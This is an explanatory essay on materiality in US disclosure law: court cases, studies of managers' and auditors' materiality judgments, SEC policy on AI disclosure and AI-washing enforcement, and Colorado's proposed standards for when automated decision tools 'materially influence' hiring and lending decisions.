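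The court compared the $2 billion in deals with the bank's total assets of $715 billion and got about 0.3%. It called 5% "a good starting place" and found that the alleged error was far below that. Total assets is a generous benchmark for a bank, but the deals were also under 5% by narrower ones. They made up 2.6% of the $76 billion category where JPMorgan had put them and less than 1% of the $212 billion category of loans. Moving them from one category to the other would have left total assets unchanged, and both categories carried some risk of default.

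The court then rejected the three qualitative factors the shareholders relied on. The shareholders had not alleged that the underlying transaction was illegal, only that the bank should have described it differently. They called Enron a key client, but it brought in less than 0.1% of the bank's revenue. The bank's shares had fallen nearly 19% after its role with Enron became public, but nothing suggested that managers had expected the label on the loans to move the price. The shareholders also had not explained how the correct label would have exposed the wider scheme.

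The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *Landmen Partners, Inc. v. The Blackstone Group, L.P.* (2011), which lawyers usually call *Litwin v. Blackstone*. Blackstone managed $88.4 billion when it sold shares to the public in June 2007. Investors alleged that its offering documents left out known problems that threatened its future revenue. Blackstone owned part of FGIC, which had insured bonds backed by risky mortgages, and had invested in the chipmaker Freescale, which had just lost an exclusive contract with its largest customer, Motorola. The investors also alleged that Blackstone hadn't explained how the falling housing market might affect its property funds.

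FGIC was 0.4% of the assets Blackstone managed and Freescale was 3.5%. The trial judge compared these figures with 5%, found only one qualitative factor present (higher pay for managers) and dismissed the case. He also calculated a later $122 million write-down of FGIC as 0.4% of Blackstone's $3.12 billion annual revenue, but the appeals court pointed out in a footnote that it was nearly 4%.

The Second Circuit accepted that both investments fell below 5% but revived the case. Blackstone had presented corporate private equity as its flagship business, and Freescale was 9.4% of the assets in that division. The omissions could also have hidden a coming change in earnings. Blackstone argued that gains on some investments might offset losses on others, but the court rejected that argument, drawing on the SEC staff's treatment of accounting errors. The property division held 22.6% of Blackstone's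 managed assets, so investors might well have wanted to know about trouble there too.

Part of the difference between the two cases is procedural. The main claim against JPMorgan was for fraud, which the shareholders had to allege in detail, while Blackstone's investors needed to allege only negligence. The court held that Blackstone's investors had a plausible case, but didn't finally decide whether the omissions were material. Procedure can't fully explain the difference, though. The court also dismissed a claim against JPMorgan that didn't require fraud, because it found no material misstatement.

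The bigger difference was that Blackstone's investors would have learned about possible losses in the part of the business the company had told them to value most, while correcting JPMorgan's accounts would have moved a small amount from one category of risky assets to another.

The Blackstone figures also show how much the benchmark matters. Blackstone earned its money largely from management fees and a share of investment profits, so an investment's percentage of managed assets was a poor guide to its effect on revenue. FGIC was only 0.4% of those assets but accounted for 69% of the fall in the private equity division's revenue in 2007. The Freescale percentage, however, measured the whole investment rather than the likely loss. If losing Motorola had cut Freescale's value by a fifth, the loss would have been 0.7% of managed assets.

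### What managers do with the discretion

The decisions companies make outside court matter much more. If a company decides that an error in past accounts was material, it must restate them and file a notice warning investors not to rely on the old ones. If the error was immaterial, the company can revise the old figures less conspicuously, adjust the current year's results, or in some cases leave the error alone. Managers therefore have a reason to prefer to call an error immaterial.

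Acito and colleagues studied how companies judge materiality by examining their correspondence with the SEC. When the SEC's staff question a company's handling of an error, the company may have to send them its materiality analysis, and the letters later become public. The researchers started with 2,748 corrections of supposedly immaterial errors that companies disclosed between 2009 and 2015. The SEC had asked for an analysis in 116 of these cases, of which 108 were usable.

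Most of the errors were well over 5%. Among the 76 cases in which managers compared the error with earnings, the median company admitted misstating at least one period's earnings by 23.7%, and three-quarters admitted to at least 7.9%. Sara Lee, the food company, sent the SEC a 13-page response about errors that exceeded 5% of net income in several periods, and concluded that the errors would not have changed a reasonable person's judgment. The SEC raised no further questions.

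The SEC tended to ask about larger and more complicated errors, so these were not typical. The researchers checked whether managers had left the worst quarters and years out of their analyses, and found no sign of it. Some of the percentages were high because earnings were unusually low, just as a $3 million error is 150% of the furniture maker's income in a bad year. In the researchers' own calculations, about half of the effects on individual quarters and years exceeded 5%, and low or near-zero earnings explained about half of those.

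But managers sometimes claimed that earnings were low when they weren't. The researchers tested 69 such claims (a few were about cash flow) by comparing each figure with the company's average over the previous three years. In 15 cases the figure was at or above the average. Three of those companies had a reasonable excuse because they were close to breaking even, which left 12 suspect claims, or 17%. When the researchers instead compared each figure with the periods just before and after it, 26% of the claims were suspect. The SEC did not challenge any of these claims.

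Managers used the qualitative factors just as flexibly. Only 52% of the analyses covered all nine. About 41% admitted that at least one factor pointed towards materiality, usually because the company could have measured the item precisely, and still concluded that the error was immaterial. That admission carried some risk. It appeared in 53% of the analyses that the SEC challenged and 13% of those it didn't, which gives the next company a reason to leave the awkward factor out. (There were only 17 challenges, so this is weak evidence.)

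The SEC openly disagreed with the company's conclusion in seven cases and refused to accept it in three, where the errors came to 59%, 93% and 222% of the relevant figure. In one of the three, it asked the company to label its accounts "restated". The company labelled them "revised", and the SEC took no further action. Acito and colleagues offer several explanations for this deference, including lax enforcement and real agreement with the companies. The SEC may also have wanted to avoid many restatements over small errors. An advisory committee had warned in 2008 that these could confuse investors.

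### How auditors set their thresholds

Auditors' thresholds are normally confidential, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US public companies, can see them. In *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019) used PCAOB inspection records to study the thresholds for 2,150 companies between 2005 and 2015. Auditors set these amounts when they plan an audit, before they know what errors they will find.

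The most common threshold was 5% of pre-tax income, but many auditors used a different benchmark, adjusted the benchmark for unusual items, or applied a different percentage. Income, revenue and assets together explained about 90% of the variation in the dollar amounts. A high figure is likely even when auditors use different methods, because almost any sensible method gives large companies far larger thresholds than small ones. The weight auditors gave each benchmark also changed with the company's circumstances, such as its financial performance.

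Choudhary and colleagues then worked out a normal range for each company and compared its auditor's threshold with that range. Auditors with looser thresholds worked fewer hours, charged lower fees and proposed smaller corrections. Clients of the auditors with the loosest thresholds were more likely to restate their accounts later. The study doesn't prove that loose thresholds caused the restatements, and the PCAOB deliberately picks riskier audits to inspect. But an auditor who looks less closely will probably miss more, so a causal link is plausible.

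A company may leave a known error in its accounts, because managers can waive a correction that the auditor proposes. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, in *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, linked waived corrections to later material misstatements and to managers' incentives to meet earnings targets. Auditors seem to have noticed the risk, since they worked harder and charged more the following year.

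### Bright lines against judgment

The main arguments for a bright line, a fixed number that decides the matter, are that it saves work and gives two companies with identical errors the same answer. A bookkeeper can divide an error by income in a minute, while a full analysis for the SEC typically runs to five or ten pages. Auditors also need some number before they start, because they have to decide how many invoices to check and can't know whether an error they haven't found will trigger someone's bonus.

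The argument against the five percent rule is that a smaller error can still hide that a company missed its earnings forecast by a cent per share. Managers who know that a 4.9% error is safe can misstate earnings by that much every quarter, in whichever direction suits them. A standard that also considers the purpose of the error is harder to plan around. A fixed percentage will also catch harmless errors when a company is close to breaking even, because five percent of its profit is then a very small amount.

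The evidence suggests that the open standard has changed how managers game the rules more than it has stopped them. Under a strict 5% rule, a manager would have to keep the error small. Under the present approach, he can admit that it was 24% of earnings and argue that the quarter was unusual. Defenders of the standard can reply that many such arguments are correct, and that a bright line would have forced pointless restatements in those cases. Both sides are partly right, but the suspect claims in Acito and colleagues' study were easy to check against the companies' own past results, and nobody at the SEC appears to have done so. A bright line would make this kind of enforcement failure less likely because the SEC would have fewer such claims to check.

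The SEC's approach is already a lopsided compromise. It initially treats an error below 5% as probably immaterial, but qualitative factors can overturn that presumption. The bulletin does not presume that an error above 5% is material until the company shows otherwise. Adding that presumption would keep the flexibility and make large errors harder to excuse, though many companies with low earnings would have to justify harmless errors.

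In March 2024 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee discussed whether to improve the definition of materiality. Ho (2024) reports in *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* that John White, a former head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, had asked around for factors that were missing or out of date and heard of none. Lynn Turner, the SEC's chief accountant when his staff wrote the bulletin, also defended it and blamed the problems on oversight, governance and enforcement.

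Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former SEC commissioner, was more worried about companies that stop thinking about a problem once they have called it immaterial. His example was an employee who embezzles $50,000 from a company with $500 billion in assets. The loss is one ten-millionth of the assets, but a system that allowed it might also allow a much larger theft. He thought Wells Fargo had made this mistake by comparing the thousands of fake customer accounts its employees had opened with its millions of real ones.

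Choudhary told the committee that managers could exploit the need for context. Ho reports that in about 2,500 audits from 2004 to 2015, managers waived every correction in 41% of cases and made every correction in only 10%. Auditors found no errors in 18%, and managers corrected some errors in the rest. In fewer than 1% of the audits, managers waived errors larger than the auditor's own threshold, and 12% of those led to restatements.

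According to *Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), a summary by the securities industry trade group SIFMA, White objected that Choudhary's data might be out of date and that many waived errors are harmless. Some cancel out over time, such as a sale booked in December that belonged in January, and others are only estimates from a sample. Choudhary replied that she had seen no evidence that the pattern had changed. Grundfest agreed with White that many small errors can reasonably be left alone, but wanted companies to check whether the errors always went in the same direction. This is a good test because honest mistakes should sometimes understate profits.

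Turner proposed requiring companies to disclose how they determine materiality and the amounts involved, which he said already worked well in Britain. Investors could then see a loose threshold before it led to a restatement. This disclosure would do less about the excuses managers make after finding a large error, unless companies also had to publish those excuses.

Much of the pressure on the committee came from people who feared a broader definition of materiality. The SEC had adopted a climate disclosure rule the day before the meeting, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sent a letter, *March 7th Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), urging the committee to reject any change to the materiality standard. Commissioner Hester Peirce repeated the overload argument from TSC in her speech to the committee, the SEC's *Change* (2024). She accepted that investors may disagree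 about non-economic concerns, but argued that all reasonable investors value financial returns.

When the committee discussed disclosure again in March 2026, the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, wanted "a minimum effective dose of regulation", guided by materiality, according to *SEC Hosts Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). If that means fewer specific requirements and more reliance on what each company considers material, investors will depend more on the kind of judgment managers made when they called a 24% error immaterial.

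## What public companies must tell investors about AI

The SEC has no disclosure rule written for AI. A public company has to tell investors about its AI only if one of the SEC's general rules covers the subject and the facts are material to a reasonable investor. A bank that uses software to score borrowers must therefore judge materiality, just as a furniture maker must when it finds an error in its inventory count. The bank's judgment is harder because there is no agreed benchmark for assessing the role of an AI system.

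Most of the general rules are in Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must put in their regular filings. AI could come up under its separate items on a company's business, its main risks, its lawsuits and the trends affecting its results (Item 303, the one in the Macquarie case). According to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), the SEC's staff said in June 2024 that they would review whether a company had described its own risks and its current or planned uses of AI, and whether it had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects. The staff added that their statement created no new obligations.

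### The committee's proposal and the chairman's reply

On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that the SEC issue guidelines for companies' AI disclosures. The committee found a "lack of consistency" that made the disclosures hard to compare, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It wanted companies to define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on internal operations separately from those on consumer-facing matters. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions.

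The proposal was fairly mild. Its drafters wanted to fit the guidance into existing items of Regulation S-K, which they called "flexible enough", according to *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net. The legal blog freewritings.law described the recommendations as based on materiality but still "fairly prescriptive". If each company defined AI for itself, investors would learn what each one meant by the word, but couldn't easily compare a bank that counts every statistical model with one that counts only chatbots.

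Before the committee voted, SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) that the general rules already make companies disclose how AI affects their results, risks and business model when the effect is material. He urged the SEC not to write prescriptive requirements for every "new thing" that affects a business. The D&O Diary, in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), doubted that the SEC would act on the recommendation but thought companies could use it as a guide to good practice.

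In a March 2026 speech to a roundtable on AI and finance, Atkins called for "materiality-based transparency" instead of disclosure checklists and restated the test from TSC almost word for word. He warned that if every new technology brings new required disclosures, "a morass of information can do more to obscure than to illuminate" (Atkins 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*). Many participants also wanted principles over prescriptive rules, according to FSOC (2026), the council of US financial regulators that hosted the roundtable. However, they were mostly discussing how regulators should supervise financial firms that use AI rather than what companies should tell investors.

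The warning about a morass repeats Justice Marshall's concern about an avalanche of trivial information, but the argument is weaker here because a required section on AI could keep the existing threshold and cover only material facts. The section would still produce clutter if companies with nothing material to report filled it anyway, and Atkins has some evidence that they would, from the SEC's earlier guidance on cybersecurity.

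The SEC has not adopted the committee's recommendation, and its policy has moved further towards general rules. In July 2026 Atkins called Regulation S-K "a grab bag of disclosure requirements untethered from materiality", according to IR Impact's *SEC chief signals fresh scrutiny of reporting regime* (2026). On November 28 President Trump said that Atkins would soon require the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", a change that wouldn't tell investors any more about what a company's software does. Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the SEC could require this.

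Without a specific rule, much depends on enforcement. David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures and that "enforcement will be present" where companies fail to disclose material information accurately. Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, linked the comments to investors' fears of an AI bubble. But the number of SEC enforcement actions continued to fall, reaching 348 in the year to September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The enforcement division's leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases.

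### Companies that claimed too much AI

The SEC's best-known AI cases concern AI washing, or exaggerating what a company's AI does. In March 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions settled charges over false or misleading claims about their use of AI and paid a combined $400,000, EconoTimes reports. Delphia had told the public that its AI used clients' own data to choose investments, but the SEC found that the company didn't have the AI capabilities it described. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

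Someone choosing an investment adviser is largely paying for how it picks investments, so a client could easily find these claims important. Both firms settled, so no court decided whether the claims were important. The firms also made them to clients, not to shareholders in a public company, so the law on investment advisers applied.

Presto Automation was a public company that sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Its case is more useful for understanding how to judge an AI system's role. In a January 2025 settlement that imposed no fine, the SEC found that Presto had failed to disclose that another company owned and ran the speech recognition in the first units it deployed commercially. Presto later switched to its own technology and claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, but the vast majority of orders needed human help.

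Suppose a restaurant pays 50 cents for each order the system takes. If software handles the order alone, most of the 50 cents is profit. If a remote worker has to step in at a cost of 30 cents, at most 20 cents is left, and the company's wage bill grows with every new restaurant it signs up. An investor who believed the claim would have valued Presto as a software business when much of it was closer to a call centre. The undisclosed supplier also mattered because a company that rents its main technology can lose it or have to pay more for it.

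Whether Presto's claim was material depended on the share of orders that needed a person, which is close to a measure of the AI's influence. Securities regulators can therefore ask precise questions about what an AI system does when investors' money depends on the answer.

All three companies overstated their use of AI, but the refused loan applicant's bank may have understated its use in its letter to her. If the bank's filings also omit AI, that omission alone isn't fraud under the SEC's main antifraud rule after Macquarie. If the bank told investors that its officers personally decide every application, while software refused a third of them, it would have made a false statement. But the statement would be material only if investors cared who decided.

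### How specific the disclosures are

In 2023, 12% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index named AI as a material risk in their annual reports, and by 2025, 72% did, according to research that *Whose Risks Count?* cites. But what the companies wrote suggests that the general rules are less effective than this increase makes them look.

The most detailed evidence on what companies tell investors about AI comes from Britain. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify AI passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 British listed companies. British law requires companies to describe their principal risks but does not name AI as one, so the results are a reasonable guide to what companies disclose under a general rule. The share of reports that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

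The researchers graded each passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. A boilerplate passage could appear unchanged in almost any report, such as a statement that AI is evolving quickly and may affect the business. A moderate passage names an area, such as compliance with AI regulation, but doesn't explain how the harm would happen or what the company is doing about it. A substantive passage describes a specific mechanism and includes concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Jaworski and Sutton give the example of a company that allocates £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the European Union's AI Act by a set date.

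In 2025 only 4.3% of reports had substantive AI risk disclosure, about one in ten of the 41.2% that mentioned an AI risk. The count is strict because the researchers gave each report the grade that most of its passages received, so one detailed paragraph among five vague ones wouldn't have been enough. On 474 passages labeled by humans, the model caught 97% of the real risk mentions, but 18% of the passages it flagged didn't mention a risk. Even so, the gap between 41.2% and 4.3% is too big to blame on the method. Jaworski and Sutton also cite a study of more than 30,000 US filings that found a similar mix of fast growth and generic detail.

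Boilerplate rarely meets the materiality test, because a sentence that could appear in any company's report adds almost nothing to the total mix of information, and no reasonable investor would miss it. Companies include it anyway because it takes little effort and may help if investors later claim that nobody warned them. Only seven of the 9,821 British company reports described a specific harm that AI had already caused.

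### Matching incidents to filings

*Whose Risks Count?* started instead with incidents and then checked the filings. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies registered with the SEC. Two language models sorted the incidents and filing passages into 24 types of risk, and a human coder checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the incident. The researchers then checked whether those filings named the type of risk that had materialised.

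Two incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, show how the matching works. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The study counted this as covered because Alphabet disclosed that type of risk in its filings before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. No passage in either filing matched that kind of harm, so the study counted it as missed.

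For half of all the incidents, no earlier filing had named the risk. The same was true of only a third of the system failures, but of nearly all of what the study calls social system harms, which are damage to public information, democratic processes and the distribution of power. Chance doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, an earlier filing would have named the risk for 29% of the social system harms, compared with 1% in the real data.

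A discriminatory loan refusal belongs to a different category, where the record is mixed. Over the whole period, the filings missed more than half of the discrimination and privacy incidents. For a broader group that also includes employment, toxic content and unsafe use, the share missed fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since, while the share for social system harms barely changed. *Whose Risks Count?* explains the difference by arguing that people who suffer discrimination can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, which turns the harm into a cost for the company. Hardly anyone has a claim when the public at large is worse informed.

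Companies that deploy AI systems, as banks usually do, warned investors of the risks less often than companies that supply them. A company's filings had already named the risk in 58% of incidents where it supplied the system, but in only 24% of those where it used one. The researchers suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. An investor in a bank is therefore less likely to learn about a faulty scoring model than an investor in the firm that built it.

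The matching was generous to companies, because a general warning about unreliable AI could count as coverage of a particular failure. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. But the share of missed incidents depends on how finely one divides the risks, falling from 50% to 42% with seven broad categories and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm is enough. The databases also rely on press coverage, which over-represents large and English-speaking companies. The researchers couldn't see what each incident cost, so they can't tell whether a company left out something material or correctly judged that its investors wouldn't care.

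### Reporting AI incidents like hacks

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues propose filling some of these gaps by copying the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules. When a company discovers a hack, those rules require it to decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material. If it is, the company has four business days to describe it on Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports. The company must also explain in its annual report, the 10-K, how it manages cybersecurity risks.

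The proposal would add an AI-incident item to Form 8-K and a standing section on AI to the 10-K, covering strategy, governance, risks and dependencies. The SEC would also issue guidance on which AI facts are material and act against false or exaggerated claims about AI, known as AI washing. Suppose a bank discovers that an update to its scoring model has been counting hospital bills as missed loan payments for five months. The bank would have to assess the damage promptly and, if the error was material, announce it that week or the next. At present it might be able to wait for its next quarterly report, or describe such an error only as something that "could" happen.

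Strauss and colleagues also want to undo changes Congress made in 2012 that let large private companies avoid public reporting. This matters more for AI than for most industries because three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC. *Whose Risks Count?* linked OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

The best evidence against the proposal also comes from cybersecurity. Researchers had found that companies that warned of cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later, which made the warnings useful to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* reports that this link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose the risk regardless of how exposed they were. A standing section on AI could easily lead companies to do the same, particularly as they already write so much boilerplate without one.

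An incident item is harder to fill with boilerplate, since the company has to describe something that happened. Its weakness is that companies would only have to report material incidents. For a company that earns $100 billion before tax, 5% of income is $5 billion, and few AI failures cost that much. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and its size may be the reason. AI incidents are also harder to recognise than hacks, because there is no intruder to detect and a wrong credit score looks like any other until somebody checks it. The incident item still seems the better half of the proposal, but companies would mostly use it to report expensive accidents.

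### Harm that costs the company nothing

Supporters of impact materiality would change the investor-based standard in US securities law, which they call financial materiality. The European Union's sustainability reporting standards combine financial and impact materiality, an approach lawyers call double materiality. The EU standards cover ten topics, such as climate change, workers and consumers, but none is specifically about AI.

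Supporters can point to a case where investor filings protected people other than investors. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research that found injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The miners didn't have to read the filings to benefit. But this took a rule written specifically for mines, and it covered records that operators could count. Harm to public debate from a search algorithm is much harder to count.

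Critics think applying impact materiality is the wrong job for the SEC. In a December 2025 speech, Atkins said that interest groups, politicians and at times the SEC itself had "weaponized" disclosure to advance social and political agendas, according to PLI's *Chairman Atkins’ Speech*. His objection is partly about the agency's mission, but there is also a practical difficulty. When the standard is an investor's interest in returns, courts have one question to answer and can check their answer against the share price. Under impact materiality, someone would have to decide whose harm counts and how to compare a thousand refused loans with one dangerous chatbot reply.

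Others argue that financial materiality is enough because harm to outsiders eventually hurts the company through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. The incident data partly support this. Companies disclose more of the harms that people can sue over, but some harms, such as those to social systems, never seem to affect the company financially. Even so, these harms don't necessarily belong in filings for investors. AI regulation could require companies to report harm directly, although the EU's AI Act requires them to report serious incidents only to authorities, not to publish the reports.

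*Whose Risks Count?* suggests that public authorities could avoid the dispute by fining companies that harm people. The fines would make the harm a financial risk to those companies, which the ordinary test covers.

Suppose a bank earns $400 million a year before tax, and its scoring model wrongly refuses 2,000 good borrowers. If each loan would have earned $1,000, the bank has lost $2 million, or 0.5% of its income. Most accountants would call that immaterial. Now suppose a regulator can fine banks $100 million for this kind of error, and the chance of a fine is 25%. The expected fine is $25 million, or 6.25% of income, so the bank's lawyers would take the model much more seriously, even though the borrowers are no worse off than before.

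Even then, the disclosure would be about the bank. It might explain in its annual report that it relies on a vendor's model to assess borrowers, that the model has made errors and that a regulator is investigating. That would be useful to shareholders, and also to journalists, regulators and lawyers looking for other people with the same complaint. But the 2,000 borrowers couldn't tell from the report that they were among those affected. To tell them, the bank would have to write to each one, which securities law doesn't require.

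## Colorado's test of material influence

Colorado's disclosure duties depend on whether AI materially influenced a decision. The state has tried to define material influence three times: in a 2024 act that never took effect, in the statute that replaced it, and in rules that the attorney general adopted in November 2026. Each attempt was difficult because a recruiter who has seen an AI score may not know how much it influenced her.

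### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

The 2024 act applied to AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as who gets a job or a loan. The act defined this term more loosely than it sounds. The AI only had to assist in the decision and be capable of changing the outcome. A program that scores job applicants would have qualified once a recruiter read its scores, because any score could have changed her decision.

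The governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General (2026). The bill concerns automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The Colorado General Assembly defined ADMT as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person.

The statute defines "materially influence" in two parts. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning a factor large enough for the law to count. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how the deployer makes the decision.

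The new definition seems to have raised the threshold. The 2024 definition set no minimum size for the AI's influence, so a score that a recruiter read and then ignored could have counted, but it shouldn't count under the new one. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which analysed an earlier draft with the same key phrase, also argued that the threshold rose, because the 2024 test was so easy to satisfy. One can argue instead that the threshold fell, since a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial.

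The statute requires that the output affect the outcome, but it is unclear whether the decision must have gone differently without the AI. The requirement suggests that it must, yet the statute lists scoring and ranking as ways of affecting an outcome, along with changing *how* the deployer decides. On a broad reading, a score affects every decision it feeds into, including the many that would have come out the same anyway.

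### Summaries, chatbots and other exclusions

The exclusion for tools that only summarise also covers tools that only organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. The definition of a consequential decision contains a second exclusion, which covers summarising only if the system produces no score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the decision.

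The attorney general's draft rules defined "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion that the software produces. Under that definition, the law would not cover a program that only condenses a CV to "six jobs in eight years", but it may cover one that adds "unlikely to stay long", because that is an inference.

General-purpose chatbots are also outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. A recruiter who asks ChatGPT to rate a candidate clearly intends it for such a decision. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), written by those two advocacy groups and the children's group Fairplay, asks the attorney general to confirm in the rules that the law covers a score from ChatGPT like any other score.

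Some exclusions depend on the purpose or the organisation rather than the tool. The law leaves out advertising, fraud prevention and routine scheduling. It treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's law on insurance algorithms. Most health-care organisations only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, though the full law applies when they hire staff.

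Finally, the statute excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses", which seems to overlap with the de minimis test. That overlap turned out to matter.

### A strict standard and a lenient one

The legislature didn't define de minimis, but it allowed the attorney general to clarify the test. On August 11, the Colorado Attorney General set out two standards in the *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public which one to adopt.

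Under the strict standard (Standard 1 in the notice), a factor is de minimis only if it had a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. Showing that other factors mattered more than an AI score is not enough to make the score de minimis. Under the lenient standard (Standard 2), a factor is de minimis if it was not substantial, and it may qualify if factors independent of the AI played a "significantly larger role".

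Suppose a recruiter's decision rests 60% on the interview, 25% on the CV and 15% on the AI score. No one can measure a recruiter's reasoning this precisely, but the percentages show how far apart the standards are. The strict standard covers the score because 15% is more than a trivial share of the decision, but the lenient standard probably doesn't, because the interview and CV together counted for more than five times as much.

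The strict standard is closer to the ordinary meaning of de minimis. The lenient one also brings back the word "substantial", which the legislature had just removed, without the loose definition that had made it easy to satisfy. A reasonable argument for the lenient standard is that the statute already excludes trivial and incidental uses. If de minimis meant only "trivial", the first half of the definition would add almost nothing, and courts try not to read words as redundant. But legislatures do repeat themselves, and calling 15% of a decision de minimis stretches the term.

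Industry preferred the lenient standard. The securities trade group SIFMA (2026) asked the attorney general to adopt a strengthened form of it, and to recognise that software that only sorts out cases for human review doesn't materially influence a decision. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) complained that even the statute's wording set a much lower threshold than California's, which covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It wanted a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a human keeps full authority over the decision.

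### The presumption of influence

Both standards in the August notice carried the same presumption that the software's output had materially influenced the decision, unless the deployer showed otherwise. For the presumption to apply, the software had to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output, set a threshold, or narrow the options. The output also had to concern the person in question and be consistent with the outcome. Finally, the decision maker had to have reviewed the output before or while deciding, or the output had to have screened the information that reached her.

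This is the reverse of the five percent rule, because an employer had to start by assuming that a score mattered. A rejected applicant can't know what the recruiter was thinking when she saw the score, but the employer can ask her to write it down.

The words about screening matter for large employers. The Colorado Attorney General's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, the draft published with the notice, gave the example of an employer whose software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview. A human might never look at the other 77 applications. Without the words about screening, the employer could say that its recruiter had never reviewed the rejected applicants' scores.

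The standards differed in how a deployer could rebut the presumption. Under the strict standard, an employer could offer evidence that the recruiter:

- recorded her own judgment before the AI output was available to her;
- never viewed the output;
- decided against it;
- applied a documented and consistent cut-off, such as a minimum grade average; or
- otherwise exercised judgment independent of the AI.

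The lenient standard's list instead described a careful reviewer. She analysed substantial information other than the AI output, that information was consistent with the outcome, she had the authority to decide based on it, and she knew the subject well enough to understand it. The draft joined these four items with "and", so it seemed to expect all of them. Even so, most conscientious recruiters would meet all four in their ordinary work, while few would think to record a verdict before opening the score.

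The lenient list also didn't mention fixed cut-offs. The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, objected to this omission (AFSA 2026). It wanted the lenient definition of de minimis combined with the strict standard's ways of rebutting the presumption, which would have given lenders the more favorable part of each. It argued that software that applies a bank's existing rule on bankruptcies or credit scores only does a clerk's job faster. If a clerk would have refused exactly the same people, the software had no influence on who was refused. An applicant might still want to know that no person had looked at her file, but that concerns importance, which Colorado's test doesn't measure.

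### One rejected applicant

Suppose a recruiter is hiring a warehouse manager. She reads an applicant's CV, along with an AI system's score of 41 out of 100 and its recommendation to reject him. She interviews him for half an hour, finds his answers on safety vague, and rejects him.

The August presumption applies under both standards, because the score was about him, she saw it before deciding, and it agreed with the outcome. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips similarly warned employers in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) that a tool that ranks or scores people will probably be covered whichever standard the state adopts.

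Under the strict standard, the employer would struggle to rebut the presumption. The recruiter saw the score before forming a view, and she agreed with it. Her examination of the primary evidence helps the employer's case, and detailed interview notes might show that she judged him independently. But the employer would have to show that the score's effect was trivial, and she can't easily prove that seeing a score of 41 didn't make her listen for weaknesses.

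The employer would probably meet the lenient standard. She reviewed substantial evidence of her own, the vague answers support a rejection, she had the authority to hire him, and she presumably knows what a warehouse manager does. The applicant would not receive a letter about the AI.

Small changes to the facts can change the result:

| What the recruiter did | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
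|---|---|---|
| Saw the score, held a poor interview, rejected him | Must probably disclose | Probably need not disclose |
| Saw the score, held an excellent interview, rejected him anyway | Must disclose | Must probably disclose |
| Recorded a rejection after the interview, then received the score | Probably need not disclose | Probably need not disclose |
| Saw only the score and rejected him | Must disclose | Must disclose |
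| Rejected him for lacking a licence that every applicant needs | Probably need not disclose | Unclear in the August draft |

The lenient standard works well in the example of the excellent interview. If the recruiter followed the AI even though her own evidence favoured the applicant, the AI's score probably decided the matter, and the employer can't show that her other information was consistent with the rejection.

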